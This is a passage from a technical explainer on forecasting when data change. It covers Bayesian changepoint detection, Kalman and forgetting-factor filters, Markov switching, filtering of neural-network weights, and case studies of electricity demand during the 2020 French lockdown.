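Under the old regime, the density at 3 is 0.0046. Under a new regime, the observation has variance 10 (9 from the prior on the mean plus 1 from the noise), so the density at 3 is 0.0804, 17.4 times as high. This raises the odds of a change from 1/99 to 17.4/99, a probability of 15%. The table shows how the next observations make clear whether a change happened, with exponential smoothing for comparison.

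| Observations after step 100 | Probability of a change since step 100 | Forecast, averaged over run lengths | Forecast, smoothing with w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 3, 3 | 91% | 2.56 | 1.08 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 99.8% | 2.86 | 1.46 |
| 3, 0 | 2% | 0.05 | 0.48 |

After the first 3, the two forecasts are about equally wrong if the level has moved, but they differ after the second observation. If it is another 3, most of the weight moves to run length 2 and the run-length forecast jumps close to the new level. If it is 0, the run-length forecast returns almost to where it was, while the smoothing forecast is still off by nearly half a unit because of the outlier. Smoothing fixes in advance how much a surprising value counts, whereas the run-length method keeps both explanations and can use later data to decide between them.

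The first 3 also changes the forecast's uncertainty. The predicted distribution now has a large hump near 0 and a small one near 2.7, and its variance has risen from 1.1 to 2.1. Adams and MacKay also saw the variance rise on 4,050 magnetic measurements from the drilling of a well, where the mean jumps between layers of rock. The run length fell towards zero at the visible jumps. They also applied the method to the changing volatility of US share prices from 1972 to 1975 and to the frequency of coal-mining disasters. They did not measure its performance against other forecasters in any of these examples.

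### If the assumptions are wrong

The assumed hazard matters less when changes are large. With a hazard of 1/1,000 in the example, the probability of a change is 2% after one observation of 3, 50% after two and 98% after three, so a tenfold error in the hazard changes the number of observations needed by about one. For a change of half a standard deviation, the same error would change that number far more, because each observation supplies only an eighth of a unit of evidence. In Halme and Koivunen's simulation of a change that size, versions of Shiryaev's test that assumed hazards of 1/50 and 1/1,000 performed much like a rule that assumes no particular rate, but only because each had its own threshold, which made up for the difference.

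The hazard can be learned from the data, for example by running the algorithm with several hazards at once and weighting each version by the probabilities it gave to past observations. This learning is slow because changes are rare. Ten changes in 1,000 steps determine the rate only to within about a third either way.

The prior for the new mean is also a guess, and a vague prior can delay the detection of a change. Raising its standard deviation from 3 to 30 spreads the probability over values that are mostly far from 3. The estimated probability of a change then drops from 15% to 3% after one observation of 3, and from 91% to 62% after two.

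Adams and MacKay also assume that each regime's parameters are independent of the last regime's. After a changepoint, all earlier data are therefore no use for estimating the new parameters. This is reasonable after a jump of 3, but not after a small change or when an earlier regime returns. They also assume that parameters stay constant within a regime, which rules out gradual drift. More recent work puts run lengths and the filters used for drifting parameters in one framework.

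Partial resets are one answer. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, start by rewriting the exact method. After each observation, the new belief about the mean is a blend:

new belief = (1 − g) × (old belief updated with x) + g × (prior updated with x)

The weight is g = mS/(1 + mS), where m = H/(1 − H) and S is the *Bayes factor surprise*, the density of x under the prior divided by its density under the current belief. In the example, S is 17.4 and m is 1/99, so g is the 15% calculated above.

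The blend has two humps and gains another with every observation, so the exact method can't summarise it with a few numbers. One approximation by Liakoni and colleagues blends the logarithms of the two beliefs instead. If both beliefs are normal distributions, the result is a single normal distribution, and the surprising observation just shortens the memory. In the example, the belief about the mean goes from being worth about 101 observations to about 86.

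This is a sensible response to a small change but a slow one to a large jump. After two observations of 3, the estimated mean is still only 0.07, compared with a forecast of 2.56 from the exact method. Liakoni and colleagues treat m as a parameter to tune for each environment. A larger value speeds up the response, but with m = 1, a single 3 would cut the memory to six or seven observations even if it was an outlier. A distribution with a single peak can't represent a 15% chance that all the old data are irrelevant. Their other two algorithms avoid this by keeping a fixed number of hypotheses, which limits the computation without merging them. In simulations, all three algorithms estimated the parameters better than other approximations and about as well as methods that need more computation.

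The worst failures happen when the noise model is wrong. In the example, a single observation more than about 3.6 from the old mean raises the probability of a change above 50%. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 produces such an observation about once in 3,000 steps, but if the true standard deviation is 1.5, this happens about once in 60 steps. Noise that is correlated over time is just as harmful, because one high value makes another likely, so the second no longer confirms a change. The model within a regime has to include this correlation, which the algorithm allows because step 1 needs only a density.

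An extreme outlier makes the method discard earlier data, even if the next observation is normal. Suppose the observation at step 101 is 10 and the next one is 0. The density of 10 under the old regime is so small that the method becomes practically certain of a change. When the 0 arrives, the old regime's weight is too small to recover, so a second change is the more probable explanation. The method treats the outlier as a regime that lasted one step and stops using the 100 observations before it.

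Robust likelihoods prevent this by assuming that some data are corrupted. If each observation has a 1% chance of being corrupted and coming from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10, the probability of a change after the value of 10 is about 4% instead of nearly 100%. A 0 at the next step lowers it again, while a second 10 raises it to about 97%. The assumption makes little difference in the original example, where two observations of 3 still lead to a probability of about 90%. The robust variant that ignored the corrupted values in the 600-step simulation also limits the influence of single observations, but it replaces the likelihood instead of modelling the corruption.

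### Networks and their checkpoints

The run-length method needs the density π(r) for every run length, averaged over all the parameter values that the last r observations leave plausible. For a normal mean, this takes one line of arithmetic. For a neural network, it would require a suitable prior over perhaps millions of parameters and an intractable integral over all of them, as Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen (2020) note in *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints*. The method would also have to keep a separate distribution over the parameters for each run length, which in practice means training one network from every possible starting date. An alternative is to train a transformer on many simulated series with changes until its forecasts approximate the average over run lengths.

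Titsias and colleagues keep a single network, train it continually, and look for changes in how well an old copy of it predicts:

1. Save a copy of the parameters, a *checkpoint*, at regular intervals.
2. After T further observations, score the checkpoint's prediction for each of them, for instance by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome.
3. For each possible date within this window, compare two explanations of the scores: one mean and variance throughout, or one pair before the date and another after it.
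4. If the best split fits much better than no split, report a change at that date. Otherwise delete the checkpoint and go on to the next one.

The test uses a checkpoint because the current network has already trained on the recent observations, so its scores on them would be biased. In the step example, the checkpoint could be the mean frozen before the change. Its squared errors average 1 before step 101 and 10 from then on, and the test checks for that jump. The test needs no prior or hazard.

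Repeated testing would eventually produce a false alarm, so the method limits the total risk. The i-th test in a regime, counting from zero, may raise a false alarm with probability (1 − η)ηⁱδ, and these probabilities add up to less than δ however many tests there are. Titsias and colleagues set η to 0.99. The allowed probability then halves about every 69 tests, so the tests become stricter as a regime gets older, and a change after a very long stable period is harder to detect.

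The test is also slower than the run-length method, which took two steps in the step example. By default, the test runs every half window, and both sides of a split must contain at least a quarter of the window. The alarm therefore comes between T/4 and 3T/4 observations after the change, or 25 to 75 steps with a window of 100. A shorter window gives faster detection but leaves fewer values for estimating the scores' mean and variance.

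Titsias and colleagues tested the method on networks that learn a series of tasks without being told when the task changes. The method consistently did better than a version of Adams and MacKay's algorithm applied to the network's scores. Its guarantee is less likely to hold in forecasting, because it assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed. That is plausible for averages over batches of unrelated examples, but the squared errors of one forecaster on one series are skewed, and multi-step forecasts from neighbouring origins cover some of the same periods, so their errors are usually correlated. Alarms based on conformal tests do not assume normality.

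After detecting a change, the forecaster must also decide what to do with the network. Titsias and colleagues mention starting a new model or sharing some parameters between the old and new models. A new network needs more data to become useful than a new estimate of a mean, which is useful after one or two observations.

### A public test of detection in real time

The ADIA Lab structural break challenge compares detection methods on a large scale. ADIA Lab, a research institution for data science and AI in Abu Dhabi, runs it on the competition platform CrunchDAO. According to CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab x Crunch* (2026), entrants in 2025 received each full series and the point where a break might have occurred, and gave one score for whether it had. In the 2026 edition, the observations arrive one at a time, and entrants must give a score after each one.

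In CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge* (2026), each series begins with a historical segment of 1,000 to 5,000 observations without a break. An online segment of 10 to 1,000 observations follows, and in half of the series it contains one permanent break at an unknown point. The break may affect the mean, variance, shape of the distribution or dependence between observations. The score, from 0 to 1, is the confidence that a break has already happened. The data include synthetic and real series, with 10,000 in the training set and 10,000 in each of the two main test sets.

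The measure of success is based on the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen series with a break gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. At each step t, the organisers compute the AUC across all series that are still running, counting a series as broken only if its break has already occurred. They then average over the steps:

TS-AUC = Σ w(t) · AUC(t) / Σ w(t)

where w(t) is the number of broken series at step t times the number of unbroken ones. Random guessing gives 0.5. A slow method loses points because a series counts as broken from the moment of its break, while its score has not yet risen.

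The score required in the challenge is almost exactly Shiryaev's probability that a change has already occurred, except that entrants don't know the new regime in advance. Only the ranking of the scores counts, so a method can do well without choosing a threshold or getting its probabilities right, both of which a forecaster has to do. Entrants also get credit for detecting changes that hardly affect a forecast of the mean, such as a change in the shape of the noise.

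ADIA Lab's *Structural Break* (2026) gives the prize pool as $100,000. CrunchDAO extended the deadline from 17 September to 1 October 2026 and plans to announce the winners at ADIA Lab's symposium on 26–28 October. Its challenge page lists no results. The 2025 edition gives some idea of the difficulty. *Structural Break Detection*, a participant's account of the seventh-place solution, reports an AUC of 88.34% on new data. This means that even when given the possible break point and all the later data, the solution ranked a series with a break below one without a break about 12% of the time.

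## Tracking parameters that move

The run-length method assumes that parameters stay constant between sudden changes. A *state-space model* instead lets them move a little at every step and treats each observation as a noisy reading of where they are. In the simplest case, the only parameter is the level μ of a series:

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

The forecaster sees only y. The level moves by a random step η with variance q, and the noise ε has variance r. The level is constant if q is zero, and the series is a random walk if r is zero.

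### The Kalman filter

The *Kalman filter*, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates the level one observation at a time. It stores the estimated level m and the variance P of the estimation error. At each step:

1. Predict. The forecast of the next observation is m. The level may have moved since the last update, so its variance rises to P⁻ = P + q.
2. Compute the *gain*, K = P⁻/(P⁻ + r).
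3. Update. When the observation y arrives, the new level is m + K(y − m), and the new variance is (1 − K)P⁻.

The gain is the share of the forecast's variance that comes from uncertainty about the level, and the rest comes from noise. If both η and ε are normal with the assumed variances, these steps are exact Bayesian inference, and no other forecast has a smaller expected squared error.

With q = 0.05, r = 1 and no initial knowledge of the level, the first four gains are 1, 0.51, 0.36 and 0.29. They then settle at a constant. In this steady state, each update removes as much variance as the next prediction adds, so KP⁻ = q and P⁻ = q/K. Rearranging the definition of the gain gives P⁻ = rK/(1 − K). Equating the two expressions yields

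K²/(1 − K) = q/r

For K = 0.2, the left side is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05. The filter with q/r = 0.05 is therefore the same as exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2, so it has the same lag in the step example.

On a series whose level wanders at this rate, the filter's expected squared error is 1.25. Repeating the last value gives 2.05, and the mean of 100 past observations gives about 2.7.

The same method works for regressions. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, use a model y = θᵀx + ε in which the vector of coefficients θ takes a random step with covariance matrix Q each time. The forecast is θ̂ᵀx, where θ̂ is the current estimate, and its variance is xᵀPx + σ², where P is now a matrix and σ² is the variance of the noise. After the outcome arrives, the update is

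θ̂ ← θ̂ + Px(y − θ̂ᵀx)/(xᵀPx + σ²)

P ← P − Pxxᵀ P/(xᵀPx + σ²) + Q

The vector Px divides the correction among the coefficients. Suppose electricity demand equals a base level plus an effect of heat, both coefficients have a variance of 0.25, and the noise has a variance of 1. On a mild day, when the heat input is 0, the filter adds 20% of the forecast error to the base level and does not change the heat effect. On a hot day, when the heat input is 2, it adds 11% of the error to the base level and 22% to the heat effect.

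### Forgetting factors and the speed of adaptation

Few forecasters know q or Q. The statisticians Mike West and Jeff Harrison popularised a simpler way to set them in *dynamic linear models*, their name for linear state-space models with normal noise. The forecaster divides the variance by a forgetting factor δ between 0 and 1 instead of adding q, so P⁻ = P/δ. *Bayesian Dynamic Modeling and Monitoring of Network Flows* (2018) describes this as discounting historical information at a rate set by δ. For a single level, the prediction divides the variance by δ and the update multiplies it by 1 − K. These changes cancel in the steady state, so K = 1 − δ. A δ of 0.8 gives a gain of 0.2, and a δ of 1 keeps the parameters constant.

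Different parts of a model can have different factors, so a forecaster might let the level change quickly and the seasonal pattern slowly. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) gives 0.97 to 0.99 as the typical range and reports that forecasts are generally not sensitive to the choice within it. But the choice matters a lot after a jump, because a factor of 0.97 halves the remaining gap between the estimate and the new value every 23 steps, while a factor of 0.99 takes 69 steps.

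Forgetting can also make an estimate unstable when its input stays inactive for a long time. During 100 mild days, the data contain no information about the effect of heat, but a forgetting factor of 0.97 still divides the variance of the estimated effect by 0.97 every day. By the end the variance is 21 times as large, and the first hot day can change the estimate drastically. Adding a constant q to the variance each day instead makes it grow linearly.

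A constant gain suits a level that drifts at a constant rate, but it works poorly when the level jumps. With q/r = 0.05, the level's steps have a standard deviation of 0.22, so a jump of 3 is almost impossible under the model. When one occurs, the update still adds a fifth of the forecast error, as it would after ordinary noise. The variance P does not respond to the jump either, because it depends on q and r but not on the observed values. Five observations after the jump, the estimate is 0.98 too low, but the filter's standard deviation for it is still 0.45. A forecaster who relies on that figure will be overconfident when the forecasts are worst.

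A permanently higher gain would shorten the lag but make the estimate noisier. If the forecaster knows when the jump happens, raising q for that step only is better. In the step example, using q = 9 just before step 101 gives a gain of 0.90 for the first new observation and 0.49 for the second. The bias is then 0.29 after one observation and 0.15 after two, compared with 2.4 and 1.92 with a constant q. When the date is unknown, the filter must estimate from the data how fast to adapt. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) uses a network to detect changes and adapts more strongly after severe ones. VIKING, another approach, estimates the variances along with the parameters.

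### Regimes that return

The Kalman filter allows the level to take any value. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, proposed a model for economic series in which parameters such as the mean growth rate switch between a few fixed values. He was motivated by the business cycle, in which recessions end and later return.

In the two-regime version that Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, sets out, a series depends on its own last value and on an intercept that differs between the regimes. The regime follows a *Markov chain*, meaning that the probability of a switch depends only on the current regime. Nobody observes the regime, so the forecaster computes its probability after each observation:

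1. Use the switching probabilities to turn the last probability of each regime into a probability for the current step.
2. Multiply each by the density that its regime gives to the new observation, and rescale so that they sum to one.

This resembles the run-length recursion, with regimes in place of starting dates. Suppose one regime has mean 0 and the other mean 3, each continues with probability 0.99, and the forecaster knows all this. After a long stretch in the first regime, one observation of 3 raises the probability of the second regime from about 1% to 48%, and another observation of 3 raises it to 99%. The forecast goes from about 0 to 1.43 and then to 2.93. The run-length method's forecasts are lower, at 0.43 and 2.56, because it isn't given the new mean in advance.

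Knowing the two means does not help if the series moves to a mean other than 0 or 3. The one-step forecast is a weighted average of the two known means, with at least 1% of the weight on each, so it always lies between 0.03 and 2.97. If the series moves to 6, the model soon puts 99% of the weight on the mean of 3 and forecasts 2.97 at every step, about 3 too low, until someone re-estimates it. If the series moves to −3, the forecasts stay near 0, about 3 too high.

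Forecasts from *Markov Switching* models also account for the chance that the current regime will end. From the second regime, the forecast in this example falls from 2.97 for the next step to 2.24 at 35 steps ahead, and eventually to 1.5. If the shift to 3 is permanent, long-range forecasts are too low, much like those of an equilibrium-correction model after a location shift. Setting the probability of leaving the second regime to zero would remove this bias, but Hamilton considers it more prudent to allow a return because, for example, a government can reverse a policy change.

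The model is hard to estimate because switches are rare. According to Hamilton, this is why most applications assume only two or three regimes and constant switching probabilities. Researchers also can't use the usual likelihood-ratio test to choose the number of regimes. If there is only one, the second regime's parameters have no true value, and the test's standard critical values don't apply. *Markov Switching* (2020), a survey, describes an extension with infinitely many possible states, so a new regime can appear at any time. There are no earlier data from a new regime, so the model must estimate its mean from a prior and the first few observations, as the run-length method does.

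Studies often plot *smoothed* probabilities, which use data from before and after each date. In the example, the filtered probability of the second regime at step 101 is 48%, but the smoothed probability is 98% once the second observation of 3 is included. Smoothed probabilities therefore make changes look easier to spot in real time than they were.

### Filtering the weights of a neural network

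A network's output is a nonlinear function h(θ, x) of its parameters θ, so the Kalman filter doesn't apply directly. The *extended Kalman filter* approximates the network by a straight line around the current parameters. Let μ be the estimated parameters, Σ their covariance matrix, R the variance of the noise and H the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, which backpropagation supplies. The filter adds qI to Σ, where I is the identity matrix, and then processes the new observation:

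S = HΣHᵀ + R

K = ΣHᵀS⁻¹

μ ← μ + K(y − h(μ, x))

Σ ← Σ − KSKᵀ

For a linear model, H is xᵀ, and these equations reduce to the regression filter. Ordinary gradient descent roughly corresponds to keeping Σ fixed at a multiple of the identity matrix, so every parameter has the same step size regardless of its uncertainty. The extended filter makes larger changes to parameters that the data have not yet determined precisely. Its linear approximation is accurate only for small changes in the parameters, so the filter is less reliable after a large jump.

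The main obstacle is the size of Σ. *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* (Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues, 2023) states that each step takes on the order of P³ operations for P parameters, because of a matrix inversion. The equations above invert only S, which has one row per output, but Σ still has P² entries to store and update. For the paper's network of 648,010 parameters, storing Σ takes about 1.7 terabytes in single precision.

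A diagonal approximation stores one variance per parameter and ignores how the errors in different parameters are related. Chang and colleagues found that this makes learning, and adaptation to change, slower. Their method, LO-FI, approximates the inverse of Σ by a diagonal matrix plus WWᵀ, where W has one row per parameter and only L columns. Each update has three steps:

1. Append the new derivatives to W as extra columns, scaled by the noise.
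2. Keep the L most important directions, which a singular value decomposition finds.
3. Add the diagonal part of what was dropped to the diagonal matrix.

With L = 10, LO-FI stores about 7 million numbers for the same network, and its cost grows in proportion to P.

Chang and colleagues tested LO-FI on classifying images of clothing. In one test, they shuffled the pixels in a new way after every 300 images, for ten rounds. In another, they slowly rotated the images. LO-FI recovered faster than gradient descent, gradient descent with a memory of ten past examples, and the diagonal filters. Its accuracy stopped improving at about L = 10. On a regression task small enough to run the full filter, the full filter learned from fewer examples than LO-FI did. The tests measure how fast networks relearn after a change, but none is a forecasting task, and shuffling every pixel is a much more drastic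 change than most series undergo.

Chang and colleagues also found that the filter can work well on changing data with q = 0, a setting that assumes the parameters never change. A few hundred images aren't enough to estimate 648,010 parameters precisely, so many of them probably remain uncertain enough for the filter to keep adjusting them. After many more observations, the same setting would make the filter slow to adapt.

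Filtering only part of the network takes less computation. *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) keeps a full covariance matrix for the last layer and a low-rank one for the hidden layers. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) instead leaves the network unchanged and filters a correction to its forecasts, using an adapter with a built-in alarm.

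### Five choices behind most of these methods

Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, describe these methods as combinations of five choices. They call the framework BONE, for Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments. Three choices concern the model:

1. The forecasting model, such as a linear regression or a network, together with its loss.
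2. An *auxiliary variable* that describes the change, such as the run length or the current regime.
3. A *conditional prior*, which is the distribution of the parameters before the next observation, given the auxiliary variable.

The other two concern computation:

4. How to update the parameters for each value of the auxiliary variable. This can be an exact formula, a linear approximation as in the extended Kalman filter, or *variational* inference, which looks for the closest distribution of a simple form.
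5. How to weight the values of the auxiliary variable. This can follow Bayes' rule or an improvised rule.

The final forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts for each value. The table shows how the methods described so far differ in the second, third and fifth choices.

| Method | Auxiliary variable | Parameters before the next observation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all data | None | Last estimate | None needed |
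| Kalman filter, LO-FI | None | Last estimate, with variance added | None needed |
| Forgetting factor | None | Last estimate, with variance divided by δ | None needed |
| Fixed window of n | Run length | Estimate from the last n observations | All on run length n |
| Average over windows | Run length | Estimate from each window | Equal |
| Run-length method | Run length | Estimate from the current run, or the initial prior after a change | Bayes' rule |
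| Markov switching | Current regime | Fixed values for that regime | Bayes' rule |
| Fixed share | Best current method | That method's own estimate | Past losses, with a minimum |

Duran-Martin and colleagues themselves place the Kalman filter, LO-FI, the run-length method and switching models in the framework. Windows also fit, because a window is a run length chosen in advance. VIKING does not fit, because it does not separate the model of the change from the model of the parameters. The auxiliary variable determines how much computation a method needs. The number of possible run lengths grows by one at each step, but if the variable records whether each past observation belongs to the current regime, its number of possible values doubles at each step.

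The framework makes it easier to see combinations that nobody has tried. Duran-Martin and colleagues propose one for data that both drift and jump. It keeps a single run length and computes the probability ν that the current regime is continuing, using the run-length method's comparison between the current estimate and the initial prior. If ν is above a threshold, the method blends the two. With μ and Σ as the current mean and covariance and μ₀ and Σ₀ as those of the initial prior, the blend is

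mean: νμ + (1 − ν)μ₀

covariance: ν²Σ + (1 − ν²)Σ₀

If ν is at or below the threshold, the method discards the current estimate and restarts from the prior. Whether or not it restarts, it then updates with the new observation.

The next table gives the forecasts of four methods after the first surprising observations in the step example. The threshold is 0.5, and the run-length method has the same settings as before (a hazard of 1/100 and a prior with standard deviation 3).

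| Observations after step 100 | Kalman filter, gain 0.2 | Run-length method | Markov switching, means 0 and 3 | Blend or restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 1.85 |
| 3, 3 | 1.08 | 2.56 | 2.93 | 2.31 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 1.46 | 2.86 | 2.97 | 2.52 |
| 3, 0 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.01 |

The new method responds most strongly to a single surprise, so it has the largest error if that surprise was an outlier. An observation of about 4 would trigger a full restart. In quiet periods, each blend adds a little of the prior's wide variance, which keeps the gain near 0.22 with these settings. The method therefore behaves like a Kalman filter that adapts faster after a surprise, and it never develops the long memory that a run-length method has in a stable regime.

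### Experiments with drift and jumps

Duran-Martin and colleagues compared four methods for forecasting electricity load one hour ahead, using 31,912 hourly observations from March 2017 to November 2020. All four updated the same network, which had two hidden layers of four units each. They were the new method, a Kalman filter with constant added variance, a run-length method that tracks only one run length and restarts from the prior at each detected change, and a method that continuously pulls the parameters back towards the prior by an estimated amount. The researchers chose the settings using the first 300 hours, about 13 days, and kept them fixed for the remaining three and a half years.

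Demand changed around 7 March 2020, when lockdown rules probably came in. The new method and the Kalman filter adapted fastest, and the new method also had the lowest error over the whole record, measured in five-day blocks. The run-length method restarted about twice a day before March 2020 and then stopped, so it adapted slowly to the change in demand. The inputs the study names are weather variables and don't include the time of day, so the run-length method was probably treating the daily cycle as a series of regime changes.

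The experiment provides little evidence about shifts in level, because preprocessing had already removed most of them. It subtracted a moving average with a half-life of 20 hours from the load, so half of any jump in level disappeared within a day. The remaining change was mainly in the daily pattern, which became much flatter.

Three simulations give a clearer picture of which method suits which kind of change:

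- Steady drift. The two coefficients of a classifier rotated by 5 degrees per step for 720 steps. The new method made the fewest errors, and the run-length method did not catch up even when it could track more run lengths.
- Drift with jumps. The coefficients moved slightly at each step and jumped with a probability of 1%. The new method, the Kalman filter and the continuous pull towards the prior did about equally well. The run-length method was worst with one run length, but it beat the new method when it could track more than three.
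- Curves that join at the changepoints. Over 100 trials, the new method had the lowest forecast error but detected far fewer changepoints than there were. A run-length method designed for joined segments found about the right number and forecast worse.

The last result is a reason not to choose a forecaster by how well it identifies when changes happened. If neighbouring regimes are similar, carrying over the old estimate can forecast better than restarting, even after a real change.

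A final simulation combined frequent extreme noise values with occasional jumps in the coefficients. The standard run-length method kept restarting after outliers, and until the first real change it did worse than a filter that assumed no change. A variant that gives less weight to observations far from the forecast had the lowest error over 30 trials.

### French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

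The lockdowns of spring 2020 tested these methods on a large, abrupt change in electricity demand. Obst and colleagues, at the French electricity company EDF, forecast national demand with a *generalised additive model*, which adds up smooth curves for the effects of temperature, time of year and other inputs, along with terms for recent demand. Such models usually had errors of around 1% in France, but in the first weeks of the lockdown the errors rose to around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

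The study trained one model for each half-hour of the day on data from January 2012 to August 2019. It then froze the curves and used a Kalman filter to adjust a multiplier for each effect. This left only ten numbers to adapt, so the filter could learn from a few days of data. The versions differ in how fast the multipliers can move:

- The static version sets Q to zero, so it weights all past data equally.
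- The dynamic version uses the constant Q that best fits the data before September 2019.
- The versions with a break also add a large variance at the start of the lockdown.

The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of demand.

| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Fixed model with a time series model of its errors | 1.34 | 4.28 | 2.65 |
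| Least squares with exponential forgetting | 1.26 | 3.94 | 1.97 |
| Static filter | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Dynamic filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Static filter with a break | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Dynamic filter with a break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The static filter was hardly better than no adaptation, because a month of new data has little weight next to more than seven years of old data. The dynamic filter cut the fixed model's error by 24% in the first month, and by 43% with the break added. The dynamic filter was also slightly more accurate than the fixed model before the pandemic, so in this case adapting did not reduce accuracy in normal times.

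Obst and colleagues had to supply the date of the break. This was reasonable for a lockdown, which the government announced, but it isn't possible for a change that nobody notices. The study also used measured temperatures instead of forecast ones, so all its errors are lower than they would have been in practice.

A filter cannot adapt to a shift until it has data from after the shift. On the first two days, 16 and 17 March, the fixed model had a root mean squared error of 3,005 megawatts (MW), and the dynamic filter with a break only reduced it to 2,674 MW. A model that used the change in demand from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, had an error of 1,984 MW. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and in the last period this model had an error of 6.09%, about twice that of the fixed model. Outside information can therefore help with a shift at the forecast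 origin, but forecasters should replace it with their own data as soon as they can.

Obst and colleagues also added a deliberately crude forecast to the combination. The daily pattern of demand during the lockdown resembled a Saturday's, so they ran the fixed model as if every day were a Saturday. Alone, this forecast had an error of 6.09% in the first month, but including it lowered the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54% because it was too low while the other forecasts were too high.

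### When adaptation made forecasts worse

A later competition shows that the wrong kind of adaptation can make forecasts worse. Entrants forecast the hourly load of an undisclosed place, averaging 1.1 gigawatts, 16 to 40 hours ahead, from 18 January to 16 February 2021. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the winning entry, which applied Kalman filters to four kinds of model. For the neural network, the filter adapted only the last layer. The table gives the mean absolute error in MW.

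| Adaptation | Linear regression | Neural network | Additive model | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 14.6 |
| Static | 15.7 | 22.9 | 17.0 | 20.5 |
| Static with a break in March 2020 | 14.4 | 35.4 | 28.4 | 27.9 |
| Dynamic, Q from data before 2020 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| Dynamic with a break in March 2020 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 16.2 |
| Dynamic, larger Q from 2020 data | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 14.3 |
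| VIKING | 11.5 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 |

All the models, including the unadapted ones, also had a correction based on their errors over the last 24 hours. An autoregression, which forecasts from recent load alone, gained almost nothing from adaptation because its inputs already reflected the change. The models with weather and calendar inputs gained the most, and the linear regression's error halved.

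The static filter with a break had worked well in France, but here it more than doubled the neural network's error. The filter restarts in March 2020 and weights all later data equally. The French test ended less than three months after the break, whereas this one began more than ten months after it. By then, the data since the break probably covered several patterns of demand, and a single restart helps only until the pattern changes again.

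The choice of Q also affected accuracy. For the additive model, the Q that best fit the calm years before 2020 let only the effect of smoothed temperature change at a noticeable rate, with a ratio of q to r of 1/256. By the steady-state formula, that ratio gives a single level a gain of about 0.06. Each model covers one hour of the day and gets one observation a day, so closing half the gap between the estimate and a new level would take about 11 days. A larger Q, chosen from 2020 data, cut the additive model's error from 15.3 to 12.4, though De Vilmarest and Goude note that it was not the best choice on earlier data.

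VIKING removes the need to choose Q by hand. It models the logarithms of the two variances as also taking random steps and estimates them together with the coefficients, although the forecaster still has to choose how fast the variances can change. Exact inference is no longer possible, so VIKING uses the closest approximation in which the coefficients and the variances are independent. Its errors were within 0.3 MW of those with the larger Q. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) later applied the static, dynamic and VIKING filters to French demand during the 2022 energy crisis.

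Combining all 28 versions of the four models gave an error of 10.9 MW, slightly better than the best single version at 11.2 MW. De Vilmarest and Goude's entry scored 10.84 MW, but they changed it by hand every few days or so, for instance switching to whichever model had done best in the last week. If they had kept their first strategy throughout, the error would have been 10.51 MW. A month of data from one place isn't enough to show which of several similar methods is best, and they conclude that they should have trusted the automatic combination.

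## Updating a neural forecaster as data arrive

The filters of the last section keep track of how uncertain each parameter is and size their corrections accordingly. Most work on neural forecasters skips this and takes an ordinary gradient step after each new observation. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting*, used a protocol that several later studies followed:

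1. The network receives a look-back window and forecasts the next H values.
2. The experiment reveals the true values.
3. The network takes one gradient step on the squared error of that forecast.
4. The window moves forward by one step, and the cycle repeats.

The score is the average error over all rounds. There is no separate test set, since the network forecasts each outcome before training on it. Pham and colleagues used the first 25% of each series as a warm-up and scored the remaining 75%. The network still has a lot to learn after the warm-up, so it can lower its error by learning quickly in general as well as by adapting to change. Most of the sharp peaks in the error curves fell in the first 40% of the data. Pham and colleagues interpret these peaks as drift, but some may have occurred because the networks had not yet learned the ordinary patterns.

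### The learning rate and forgetting

The learning rate sets the size of each step. As with the weight in exponential smoothing, a large value makes the forecaster follow noise as well as real changes, and a small one makes it lag behind the changes.

In a model with inputs, the effect of a given learning rate also depends on the size of the inputs. For a linear forecaster with a 60-step window and a constant, one plain gradient step removes a fraction of the error on the same window that is proportional to one plus the sum of the squared inputs. That total is about 61 in the old regime of the step example and about 601 once the whole window lies in the new regime. A learning rate that removes 20% of the latest error in the old regime would then remove 197%, leaving an error almost as large with the opposite sign. Many neural forecasters instead use Adam, an optimiser that limits such overshooting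 by rescaling each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients.

A second drawback of fast updating is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of what a network learned earlier when it trains on new data. The network uses the same weights for every pattern, so steps that improve its summer forecasts can erase what it learned about winter. This matters only if the old regime returns, because the network then has to learn it again.

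A common remedy is *experience replay*, which stores past examples and mixes them into each update. These examples also pull the network back towards the old regime, much as old observations do in a long window. Pham and colleagues point out that a forecaster has to predict this winter's demand, not reproduce last winter's, though the two will probably look similar.

### FSNet: a fast correction for each layer

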